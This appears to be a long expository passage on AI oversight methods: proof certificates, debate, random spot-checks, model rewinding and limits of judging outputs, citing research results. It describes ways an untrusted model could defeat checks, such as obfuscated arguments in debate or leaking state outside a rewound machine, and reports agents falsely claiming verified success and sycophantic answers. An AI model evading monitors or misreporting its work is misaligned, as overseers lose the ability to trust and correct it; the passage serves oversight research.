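A writer can also show that an argument is not circular by numbering its statements so that each one cites only lower-numbered statements. The overseer checks this by comparing the two numbers at every citation. If a forward reference is not part of a circle, renumbering can remove it. In the ten-step proof where step 3 cites step 9, no renumbering works, because the citations form a loop and some statement would need a number lower than itself.

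Short certificates exist even for the hardest check in the earlier comparison of one-pass limits, which is whether a conclusion follows when statements have several alternative derivations. To show that it follows, the writer numbers the statements so that each one is an assumption or has a derivation that uses only lower-numbered statements. To show that it doesn't follow, a critic marks each statement "reached" or "not reached". The overseer then checks that every assumption is marked reached, that the conclusion isn't, and that no unreached statement has a derivation that uses only reached ones. In the circular proof, the critic marks the premise and steps 1 and 2 as reached and the other steps as not reached, which takes 11 bits and is enough to show that the theorem is unsupported.

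These tests need only lookups and comparisons, and the overseer accepts if all of them succeed. The circuit bound therefore doesn't rule out running the tests in one pass, although it may rule out finding the numbers or marks in one pass. The certificates work only if the overseer knows which statements each step actually uses and each inference is valid, so they don't help with a step that cites the right lemma but misapplies it.

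### How large a certificate has to be

The theory of such certificates comes from research on computer networks. In *Proof labeling schemes*, Korman, Kutten and Peleg asked what resources it takes to verify a global property locally. Feuilloley (2019) explains in *Introduction to local certification* that the idea grew out of work on networks that recover from faults by themselves. Each computer, or node, repeatedly compares its stored information with its neighbours' and raises an alarm if it finds an inconsistency. In a certification scheme, some set of labels must make every node accept if the property holds, and at least one node must reject, whatever the labels are, if it doesn't.

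Göös and Suomela (2011), in *Locally Checkable Proofs*, classified properties by the number of label bits each node needs. In this selection, n is the number of nodes and the sizes leave out constant factors:

| Property of a network | Bits per node |
|---|---|
| A path of two-way links joins two given nodes | 1 |
| No path leads from one given node to another | 1 |
| Two colours are enough to give linked nodes different colours | 1 |
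| Two colours are not enough | log n |
| A given set of links forms a tree that reaches every node | log n |
| Three colours are not enough | at least n²/log n |
| The network has a symmetry | n² |
| The network is connected | no certificate works |

The last row is compatible with the distance marks because in this theory the network accepts only if every node accepts, and nobody adds anything up. If two separate connected networks each have labels that make all their nodes accept, and we treat them as one network, every node keeps the same neighbours and labels, so all of them still accept. The weighted sum avoids this problem because it counts the 0s in the whole drawing.

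If the network is known to be connected, the nodes can agree on a single starting point without a sum. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) describes the standard certificate for a tree, in which each label contains the names of the root and the next node towards it, and the distance to the root. Each node checks that its neighbours' labels contain the same root name as its own, so if every check passes, the whole network agrees on the root.

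Any computable property of a connected network with n nodes can be certified by giving each node a complete map of the network, which takes about n² bits per node. For 1,000 nodes, a map with one bit for each pair of nodes takes 499,500 bits. Certifying symmetry requires n² bits per node, up to a constant factor. *Complexity landscape for local certification* (2025) proves that for every rate of growth between log n and n², some property needs certificates that grow at that rate.

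### Formal proofs

A proof in a formal language such as Lean is also a certificate. Finding the proof may take years, but Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules, only has to check that each step follows from what came before. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, this is possible because each step has exactly one meaning and the proof consists of units with explicit premises and conclusions, so the program can check each unit separately.

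The kernel can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, for instance if the model left out a case when it wrote the statement. Even if the statement is right, its practical consequences may be unclear. Suppose a model proves in Lean that a quantum computer can quickly solve a mathematical problem related to encryption. The kernel can confirm the proof, but cryptographers would still have to work out whether the encryption in use depends on that exact problem, and whether the attack is fast enough to matter at real key sizes.

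Formal proofs can also take a lot of work to produce. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* notes that formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

### Structured proofs in ordinary language

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary mathematical prose. A model rewrites a proof as modules, each containing its premises, conclusion, argument and a list of the other modules it relies on. These dependencies must not form a circle. The model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the conclusions that module relies on are correct. A final model call combines the reported errors into a verdict.

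If every module is short, relies on few others and needs few definitions from elsewhere, a longer proof needs more calls but not more text per call. In one olympiad solution, a result showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d, but a later lemma used it as if all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. Rewriting the solution put the two statements side by side, and the checker flagged the difference.

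The paper compares this method with an ordinary judge that reads the whole proof, on three sets of proofs:

- **Competition mathematics (200 proofs):** After eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps. The modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
- **Research papers (100 papers with 109 known errors):** The modular method found more errors and raised fewer false alarms, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.
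- **AI proofs of research problems (16 proofs with 24 errors):** In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors and the ordinary judge 54%. About three quarters of the errors that each method reported were real.

On the competition proofs, the method still beat the ordinary judge when the model graded the rewritten proof in one call instead of module by module. Part of the gain therefore comes from stating the proof more clearly rather than from the separate checks.

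*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) translates ordinary proofs into Lean. A language model first draws a graph of which steps use which. A program checks the graph for cycles, forward references and steps that nothing later uses. Other models then turn each step into a separate Lean lemma, whose proof may use only the steps that the graph allows. Without this restriction, a prover can skip steps. In one case it proved step 3 directly from step 1, although the original argument went through step 2, so the formal proof no longer tested that argument.

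The test set contained 184 undergraduate proofs. Cabral and colleagues gave a step zero if its Lean code didn't compile, and otherwise scored it by how well it kept the original step's meaning and dependencies. ProofFlow averaged 0.545 out of 1, against 0.123 for translating a whole proof at once and 0.072 for translating it step by step with all earlier steps available. The comparison favours ProofFlow somewhat, because its steps automatically get full credit for their dependencies, while a language model judges the dependencies of the other methods' steps. Without the restriction on dependencies, ProofFlow scored 0.417.

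All the steps compiled in only 37.5% of the proofs. The main obstacle was translation, which failed in 38.9% of the steps, mostly because the Lean code did not mean the same as the original sentence. The prover failed in only 5.6%. Each proof took about 32 minutes and 94,000 tokens. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

ProofFlow could also hide the kind of flaw an overseer is meant to find. If the program finds a cycle in the graph, it prompts the language model to improve the graph. This makes sense if the model misread a sound proof. But if the proof really is circular, the model might repair it, and Lean would then accept an argument that the author never gave. An overseer should report the cycle instead.

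### Rules for an agent's actions

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour to judge what AI agents do. A language model splits the user's instructions into small conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the agent's record. A logic solver then decides whether the facts meet all the conditions together.

In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver confirms that the trip is within budget but rejects the dates. However, the formal rule only requires the stay to start on or after the day of arrival. Even a solver that applied this rule correctly would accept a stay starting on 20 March, which the user's instruction forbids.

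Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6% over ordinary language-model judges. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the gain averaged across seven agents was 28 percentage points on a test of deception, 16 on a test of safe behaviour and 9 on VitaBench, which tests whether agents follow users' constraints. The VitaBench gain fell to 5 points when the ordinary judge could write and run Python checks. A judge with seven billion parameters detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy.

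These figures measure agreement with other AI systems. Three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, set the correct labels by majority vote, so errors they share would count as correct. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes splits the instructions wrongly or extracts a wrong fact.

### Adding an opponent

An opponent can make a large certificate unnecessary. *A hierarchy of local decision* (2016) lets a prover and a disprover take turns labelling a network. With three turns, certifying a symmetry takes labels of about log n bits instead of n², because a false symmetry fails at some pair of nodes, which the opponent can name in a few bits. Some properties, however, can't be certified with such short labels in any fixed number of turns. Kol, Oshman and Saxena (2018) similarly found in *Interactive Distributed Proofs*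 that interacting with a prover reduces communication exponentially for some problems, while others still require a lot of it.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed for AI oversight in 2018, two models defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose the question is whether a string of a million binary digits contains an even number of ones, and Alice says it does. After each digit, she writes down whether the count so far is even or odd. Bob disagrees and names one position. The judge reads the 20-bit position and three more bits: the digit there and Alice's entries before and after it.

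If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her entries doesn't follow from the one before, because otherwise the last entry would be right. Bob can name that entry and win. If all her entries are correct, any accusation fails when the judge checks it. In both cases the judge reads only 23 bits, even though the question is about a million digits.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any property that a circuit can compute. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the smallest sufficient number of bits the debate query complexity.

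The method is close to the best possible. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^k − 1 different positions over all possible debates. If the answer depends on all of a million digits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err in up to a third of cases would save at most a few bits.

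Debate also works for computations too long to write down. Alice states what the machine's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They divide that half in the same way until one step remains, so a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps takes 1,000 rounds. To spare the judge reading all the rounds, Alice also writes out how the judge would evaluate them, and Bob points to one error in that evaluation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the properties a judge can decide by reading a constant multiple of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length. This class includes every problem in P and NP.

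The judge does a few lookups and one comparison, which one-pass language models did well in the bandwidth tests. The debaters do the long serial computation.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If Alice writes out a fixed computation, Bob can find a mistake by running it himself and looking for the first of her values that differs from his. That value must be wrong, because its inputs were correct. This takes Bob about as much computation as it takes Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic limit holds when both debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models follow it.

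Many arguments are not computations that an opponent can rerun. A dishonest debater may present 1,000 plausible steps to a conclusion that the opponent knows is false, and the opponent may be unable to tell which step fails. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *How to Avoid Debate*. An opponent who has to guess the faulty step has one chance in 1,000 of being right. If the judge treats failure to find it as proof that the argument is sound, a liar can win by making arguments long and obscure. But if the judge gives that failure no weight, an honest debater can never establish anything with a long argument.

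Debate also requires one of the two models to argue for the truth and to be about as capable as the other. Chen and colleagues note that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting. Two copies of the same model might also overlook the same mistake.

Judges can get even small checks wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments in which each person judged only one step of an argument. The judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. But they also cite studies that support debate, in which human and AI judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers than when a single model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

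### Checking a single untrusted model

A judge who trusts neither debater could check parts of an output at random. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with J requirements. If the schedule violates one of them, a single random check finds the violation with probability 1/J. With 200 requirements, the judge would have to check 190 different ones for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas a debater who knows where it is could point to it at once. More checks also make a correct schedule more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and one failed check means rejection, a correct schedule passes 100 checks only about 37% of the time.

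Random checks work much better if a wrong result requires many errors. Chen and colleagues study computations that repeatedly consult an "oracle", a source whose inner workings the verifier can't examine, such as human judgment or a database. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. To support a wrong result for such a computation, a model must misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers. The model first commits to a list of answers. The verifier then checks that the list leads to the claimed result and compares a random sample of it with the oracle's answers. The number of comparisons needed depends on ε, not on the length of the computation.

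In this setting, one of their protocols needs on the order of 1/ε questions to the oracle and a fixed number of exchanges with the model. It is secure only against a model with limited computing power. Protocols that also hold against unlimited computing power require more work from the verifier. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial instead, a single question is enough, again only against a model with limited computing power.

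Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the result depends on every answer, a single false answer can reverse it, and a verifier without a truthful opponent has no efficient way to find the false answer. Checking for non-local flaws often involves this kind of dependence. Suppose the oracle is an expert who says whether each of 1,000 steps in a proof is valid. The proof passes only if every step is judged valid, so one false answer can let a flawed proof through.

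Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions this check needs. If 100 experts judge each of 1,000 steps, a flawed proof can pass when about 50 of the 100,000 answers are false, or one in 2,000. Finding a false answer by random checks takes on the order of 2,000 questions, twice as many as asking one expert about every step.

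### Rewinding the model

A model with access to the verifier's earlier questions could adapt its later answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by saving a copy of the model's state once it has computed its answers. The verifier restores that copy before each question, so earlier questions can't affect the model's response. This removes the need for cryptography, and the protocol holds even against a model with unlimited computing power, though it still requires a robust computation.

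Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels, and the computation asked it about many random sets of six pixels and took the majority. They chose 50 images for which this majority was robust. These are the median costs, with times relative to running the whole computation directly:

| Oracle answers in the computation | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Model's time |
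|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46× | 117× |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17× | 61× |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

The number of questions hardly changes because the robustness stayed at about 0.31. If 31% of the answers are false, 77 random checks miss all of them less than once in two trillion attempts. The verifier saves time only on the largest computations, because the experiment looked up each oracle answer in a table, which takes almost no time. If each answer required a person or a large model, asking 80 questions instead of 67 million would save far more time, and the model's extra work would be small by comparison.

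The experiment measures the protocol's overhead but doesn't show that the protocol is needed. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random samples without help from the model. The protocol becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the test included neither. The timings also count saving and restoring the model as taking no time, although each restoration of a large model means copying its state. Restoring the model must also erase everything it has learned since the saved point. If the model can write to a file or send a message outside the restored machine, it can keep track of the questions, and the guarantee no longer holds.

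## Properties that the output alone does not determine

Longer reasoning, certificates and opponents can help an overseer that lacks depth or bandwidth. Other limits apply to every overseer that reads the same text, even a person with unlimited time. Suppose an agent ends its work with "All 40 tests pass." The sentence looks the same whether or not it is true. If 70% of such reports are true, an overseer with no other evidence makes the fewest errors by accepting every report, and it is still wrong 30% of the time.

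A text does not determine a property if the same text can require different verdicts in different situations. The verdict may depend on a fact outside the text, the property may belong to a set of outputs rather than a single one, or people may disagree about what is acceptable. What a program will do on every possible input is a separate problem, because the code determines it but no algorithm can always work it out.

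### When the deciding fact is somewhere else

An answer can quote a technical standard correctly and still be wrong because a newer standard has replaced it. The old standard's text can't show this, since it was written before the replacement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four AI judges on 48 such replacements among RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited the old document. The same answer was correct for an earlier date, so a judge could not succeed just by objecting to old documents.

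The judges received the title, date and abstract of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. In some runs they also received a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, three judges caught all 48 errors and the fourth caught 47. A lookup that flags whatever the record lists as replaced also catches all 48, without a language model.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught for the right reason:

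| Judge | Both texts, no record | Damaged record | Damaged record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Plain lookup | – | 0 | 0 |

The judges still had both texts alongside the damaged record, but they passed most of the wrong answers. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped them catch few of the wrong answers that the damaged record had made them miss. The warning worked for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers that cited a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these from the texts alone, none with the damaged record, and eight again with the warning. It seems to have switched from relying on the record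 to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

The texts can suggest whether one document replaced another, but they don't determine it. Every update that a judge mistook for a replacement had nearly the same title as the older document. In a pilot with 24 replacements, Gemini gave the right reason for 11 errors when it had only the citation, 22 when it had both texts and 24 when it had a correct record. The 11 it explained from the citation alone must have come from its training or from guesswork. The samples are small, and the results depend on which entries were deleted. Claude stopped catching one of 11 errors in the pilot, but eight of 17 in the main test.

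Reports by AI agents raise the same problem. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), agents failed 45 tasks and wrote a final report on 35 of them. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement, so an overseer could not use that claim to tell failures from successes.

Judges do better when they can inspect the agent's working environment. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let judges use tools to inspect the websites, files, databases and office documents involved in 155 tasks. The judges' average F1 rose by 0.13, to 0.72. An overseer also has to use the evidence it gets. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, gave a fresh judge the final images that two agents had already received. From those images, the judge could recognise 70% of one agent's false claims of success and 81% of the other's.

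More computation helps an overseer determine a fact only if the fact follows from information the overseer already has. A developer can also have the overseer check something easier, such as whether an answer agrees with the record. A lookup is enough to do this perfectly, but it can't check claims about anything the record leaves out.

### When the property belongs to a set of outputs

Two private roads each have two drivers, who ask an assistant which side to keep to. Either side is fine as long as both drivers on a road get the same answer.

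| | North road, driver 1 | North road, driver 2 | South road, driver 1 | South road, driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | left | left | right | right |
| Second set | left | right | left | right |

The first set is safe and the second will cause collisions. Both contain "keep left" twice and "keep right" twice, so a judge that reads one answer at a time returns the same four verdicts for both, and no way of combining the verdicts can tell the sets apart. Even if the judge is told which driver received each answer, a sum of its scores still fails, for the same reason as it did on the report in two currencies.

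Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed the general theory for computer security. A trace is the record of one run of a system. A trace property is a set P of permitted traces, and a system with possible traces T satisfies it if every one of them is permitted:

T ⊆ P

A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if its whole set of traces is one of them:

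T ∈ H

One example is the rule that the average response time over all runs must not exceed one second. Whether a three-second delay in one run is acceptable depends on the delays in the other runs.

An overseer that rejects outputs one by one cannot break a trace property, because the remaining traces still satisfy it, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing every trace except those that output the secret bit leaves only outputs that were allowed before, but they now reveal the secret. Similarly, a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring stories could leave a developer with many copies of one story.

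The number of outputs that a judge must compare depends on the property. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) distinguishes trace properties, which can be checked one trace at a time, from properties that require comparing two or more traces. Checking agreement between drivers requires two outputs. No fixed number is enough to determine diversity, because a system that sometimes answers differently could still produce any number of identical answers. A judge can only estimate diversity from a sample. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did this for 42 models and found an average similarity score of 0.82 between responses to the same prompt and 0.78 between responses to paraphrases of it.

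Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how consistently models judge a conflict when each side asks about it. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and presented each conflict once from each side. In one, a 15-year-old was angry at a mother who had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and a model told each of them that they were not at fault. DeepSeek told both sides they were not at fault in 43% of cases through its consumer website and in 82.3% through its API. The forum had blamed one side in each conflict, so a judge that knew the forum's verdict could reject one of the two answers. Without the verdict, a judge needs both answers to notice that the model sides with whoever is asking.

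None of the drivers' answers is false, but some inconsistencies do involve a false answer. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), two answers from Claude 4.7 about secure web connections each scored at least 9 for quality. One stated that HTTPS guarantees encryption and validates the site's domain, and the other that it guarantees only encryption. At least one must be wrong, so a perfect judge of single answers would catch the error.

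The drivers therefore benefit from access to both answers, but not from more computation on each one. A developer can also change the rule to "always answer left", which a judge can check one answer at a time. The new rule guarantees agreement but rejects a system that always answers "right".

### When the property covers every input to a program

A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, meaning which inputs it runs forever on and what results it gives on the rest. "Returns 0 for every input" is behavioural, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide whether a program has it for every program in a general-purpose language. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, in terms of the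 sets of numbers that programs can list.

No checker can always decide whether a program returns 0 for every input, because it could then also decide whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that first runs A on i and then returns 0, whatever its own input is. The new program returns 0 for every input exactly when A stops on i, so checking the new program would tell us whether A stops. The argument extends to another property if we replace "returns 0" with the behaviour of some program that has the property. If a program that never stops also has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

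*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must stay within its refund limit. No checker for arbitrary programs can be sound (never accept a bad program), complete (never reject a good one) and certain to finish. A checker can still have any two of these properties.

Suppose the limit is $100 per refund and programs can move money only through a command called *pay*. A checker could accept a program only if every payment has the form *pay(min(x, 100))*. It can check this by reading the code, and every program it accepts respects the limit. It also rejects a harmless program that only runs *pay(40)*. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this checker, because the checker tests how the code is written and rejects some harmless programs.

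A checker can also be right about every program in a sufficiently restricted language. If programs have no loops and only finitely many possible inputs, the checker can test every input, though this may take too long. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take 585 years.

Some output properties remain undecidable even when every program is required to stop eventually. For example, a program can take a number n, run program A on input i for n steps, and return 1 if A has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but deciding whether it ever returns 1 means deciding whether A stops on i. Rice's paper contained a version of the theorem for functions that give a result on every input.

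*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that every non-trivial alignment property of a general-purpose AI system is undecidable. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all such systems, but not a proof about a particular system. Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

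More access doesn't help here, because the overseer already has the whole program. More computation can find an input that breaks the rule, but a long search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such input exists. It is more useful to change what the overseer checks. It can ask the programmer for a formal proof and check that, or check each refund just before the money goes out.

### When people disagree about what is acceptable

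Two relatives may disagree about whether a eulogy should contain a joke. An overseer that gives the eulogy a single verdict can't agree with both. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to turn this into a theorem. The argument divides whatever the prompt X leaves out into resolvable context Cᵣ, which someone could supply, and subjective context Cᵤ, such as taste. The subjective gap is

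δᵤ = I(Cᵤ; Y | X, Cᵣ) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and I is the part of that uncertainty that learning Cᵤ would remove for someone who already knew X and Cᵣ. Majumdar concludes that if δᵤ is above zero, no deterministic verifier that receives only the prompt and the output can be fully accurate.

The proof starts from the fact that such a verifier accepts a fixed set of outputs for each prompt. If it were fully accurate, every evaluator would accept exactly this set. Majumdar then infers that knowing the evaluator would give no information about the output, which would make δᵤ zero.

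That last step is wrong, because people can write different outputs and still accept the same ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-word greeting. Ann always writes "Hello" and Ben always writes "Hi", but both accept either word and nothing else. If each is equally likely to be the evaluator, knowing which one it is removes all uncertainty about the output, so δᵤ is 1, its maximum. Yet a verifier that accepts only those two words always agrees with both of them.

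The conclusion does hold if evaluators differ in what they accept, a condition that Majumdar treats as equivalent. If 70% of the relatives would accept the eulogy, no single verdict can agree with more than 70% of them. Choosing the verdict at random does no better on average, so it matters little whether the verifier is deterministic.

The verifier also isn't told whose standard to apply, which matters much more. If the overseer also receives the evaluator's standards, the question can have one right answer for each evaluator. Under Majumdar's second theorem, extra context can close only the resolvable gap, but the theorem assumes that this context carries no further information about Cᵤ, which excludes asking people about their taste. How much disagreement an overseer can resolve therefore depends on whether people have stable standards and can explain them.

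More computation may help an overseer predict what a given person would accept, but it can't make one verdict acceptable to everyone. A developer can instead ask what share of readers would accept a text, or whether the text follows a written set of rules. This kind of disagreement arose even in the test with internet standards. All four judges flagged an answer that cited an older specification for internet routers, although the publisher's index lists the newer one only as an update. Shah and colleagues concede that someone asking which document specifies the protocol could reasonably prefer the newer version. The question "Has the publisher replaced this document?" would have had only one right answer.
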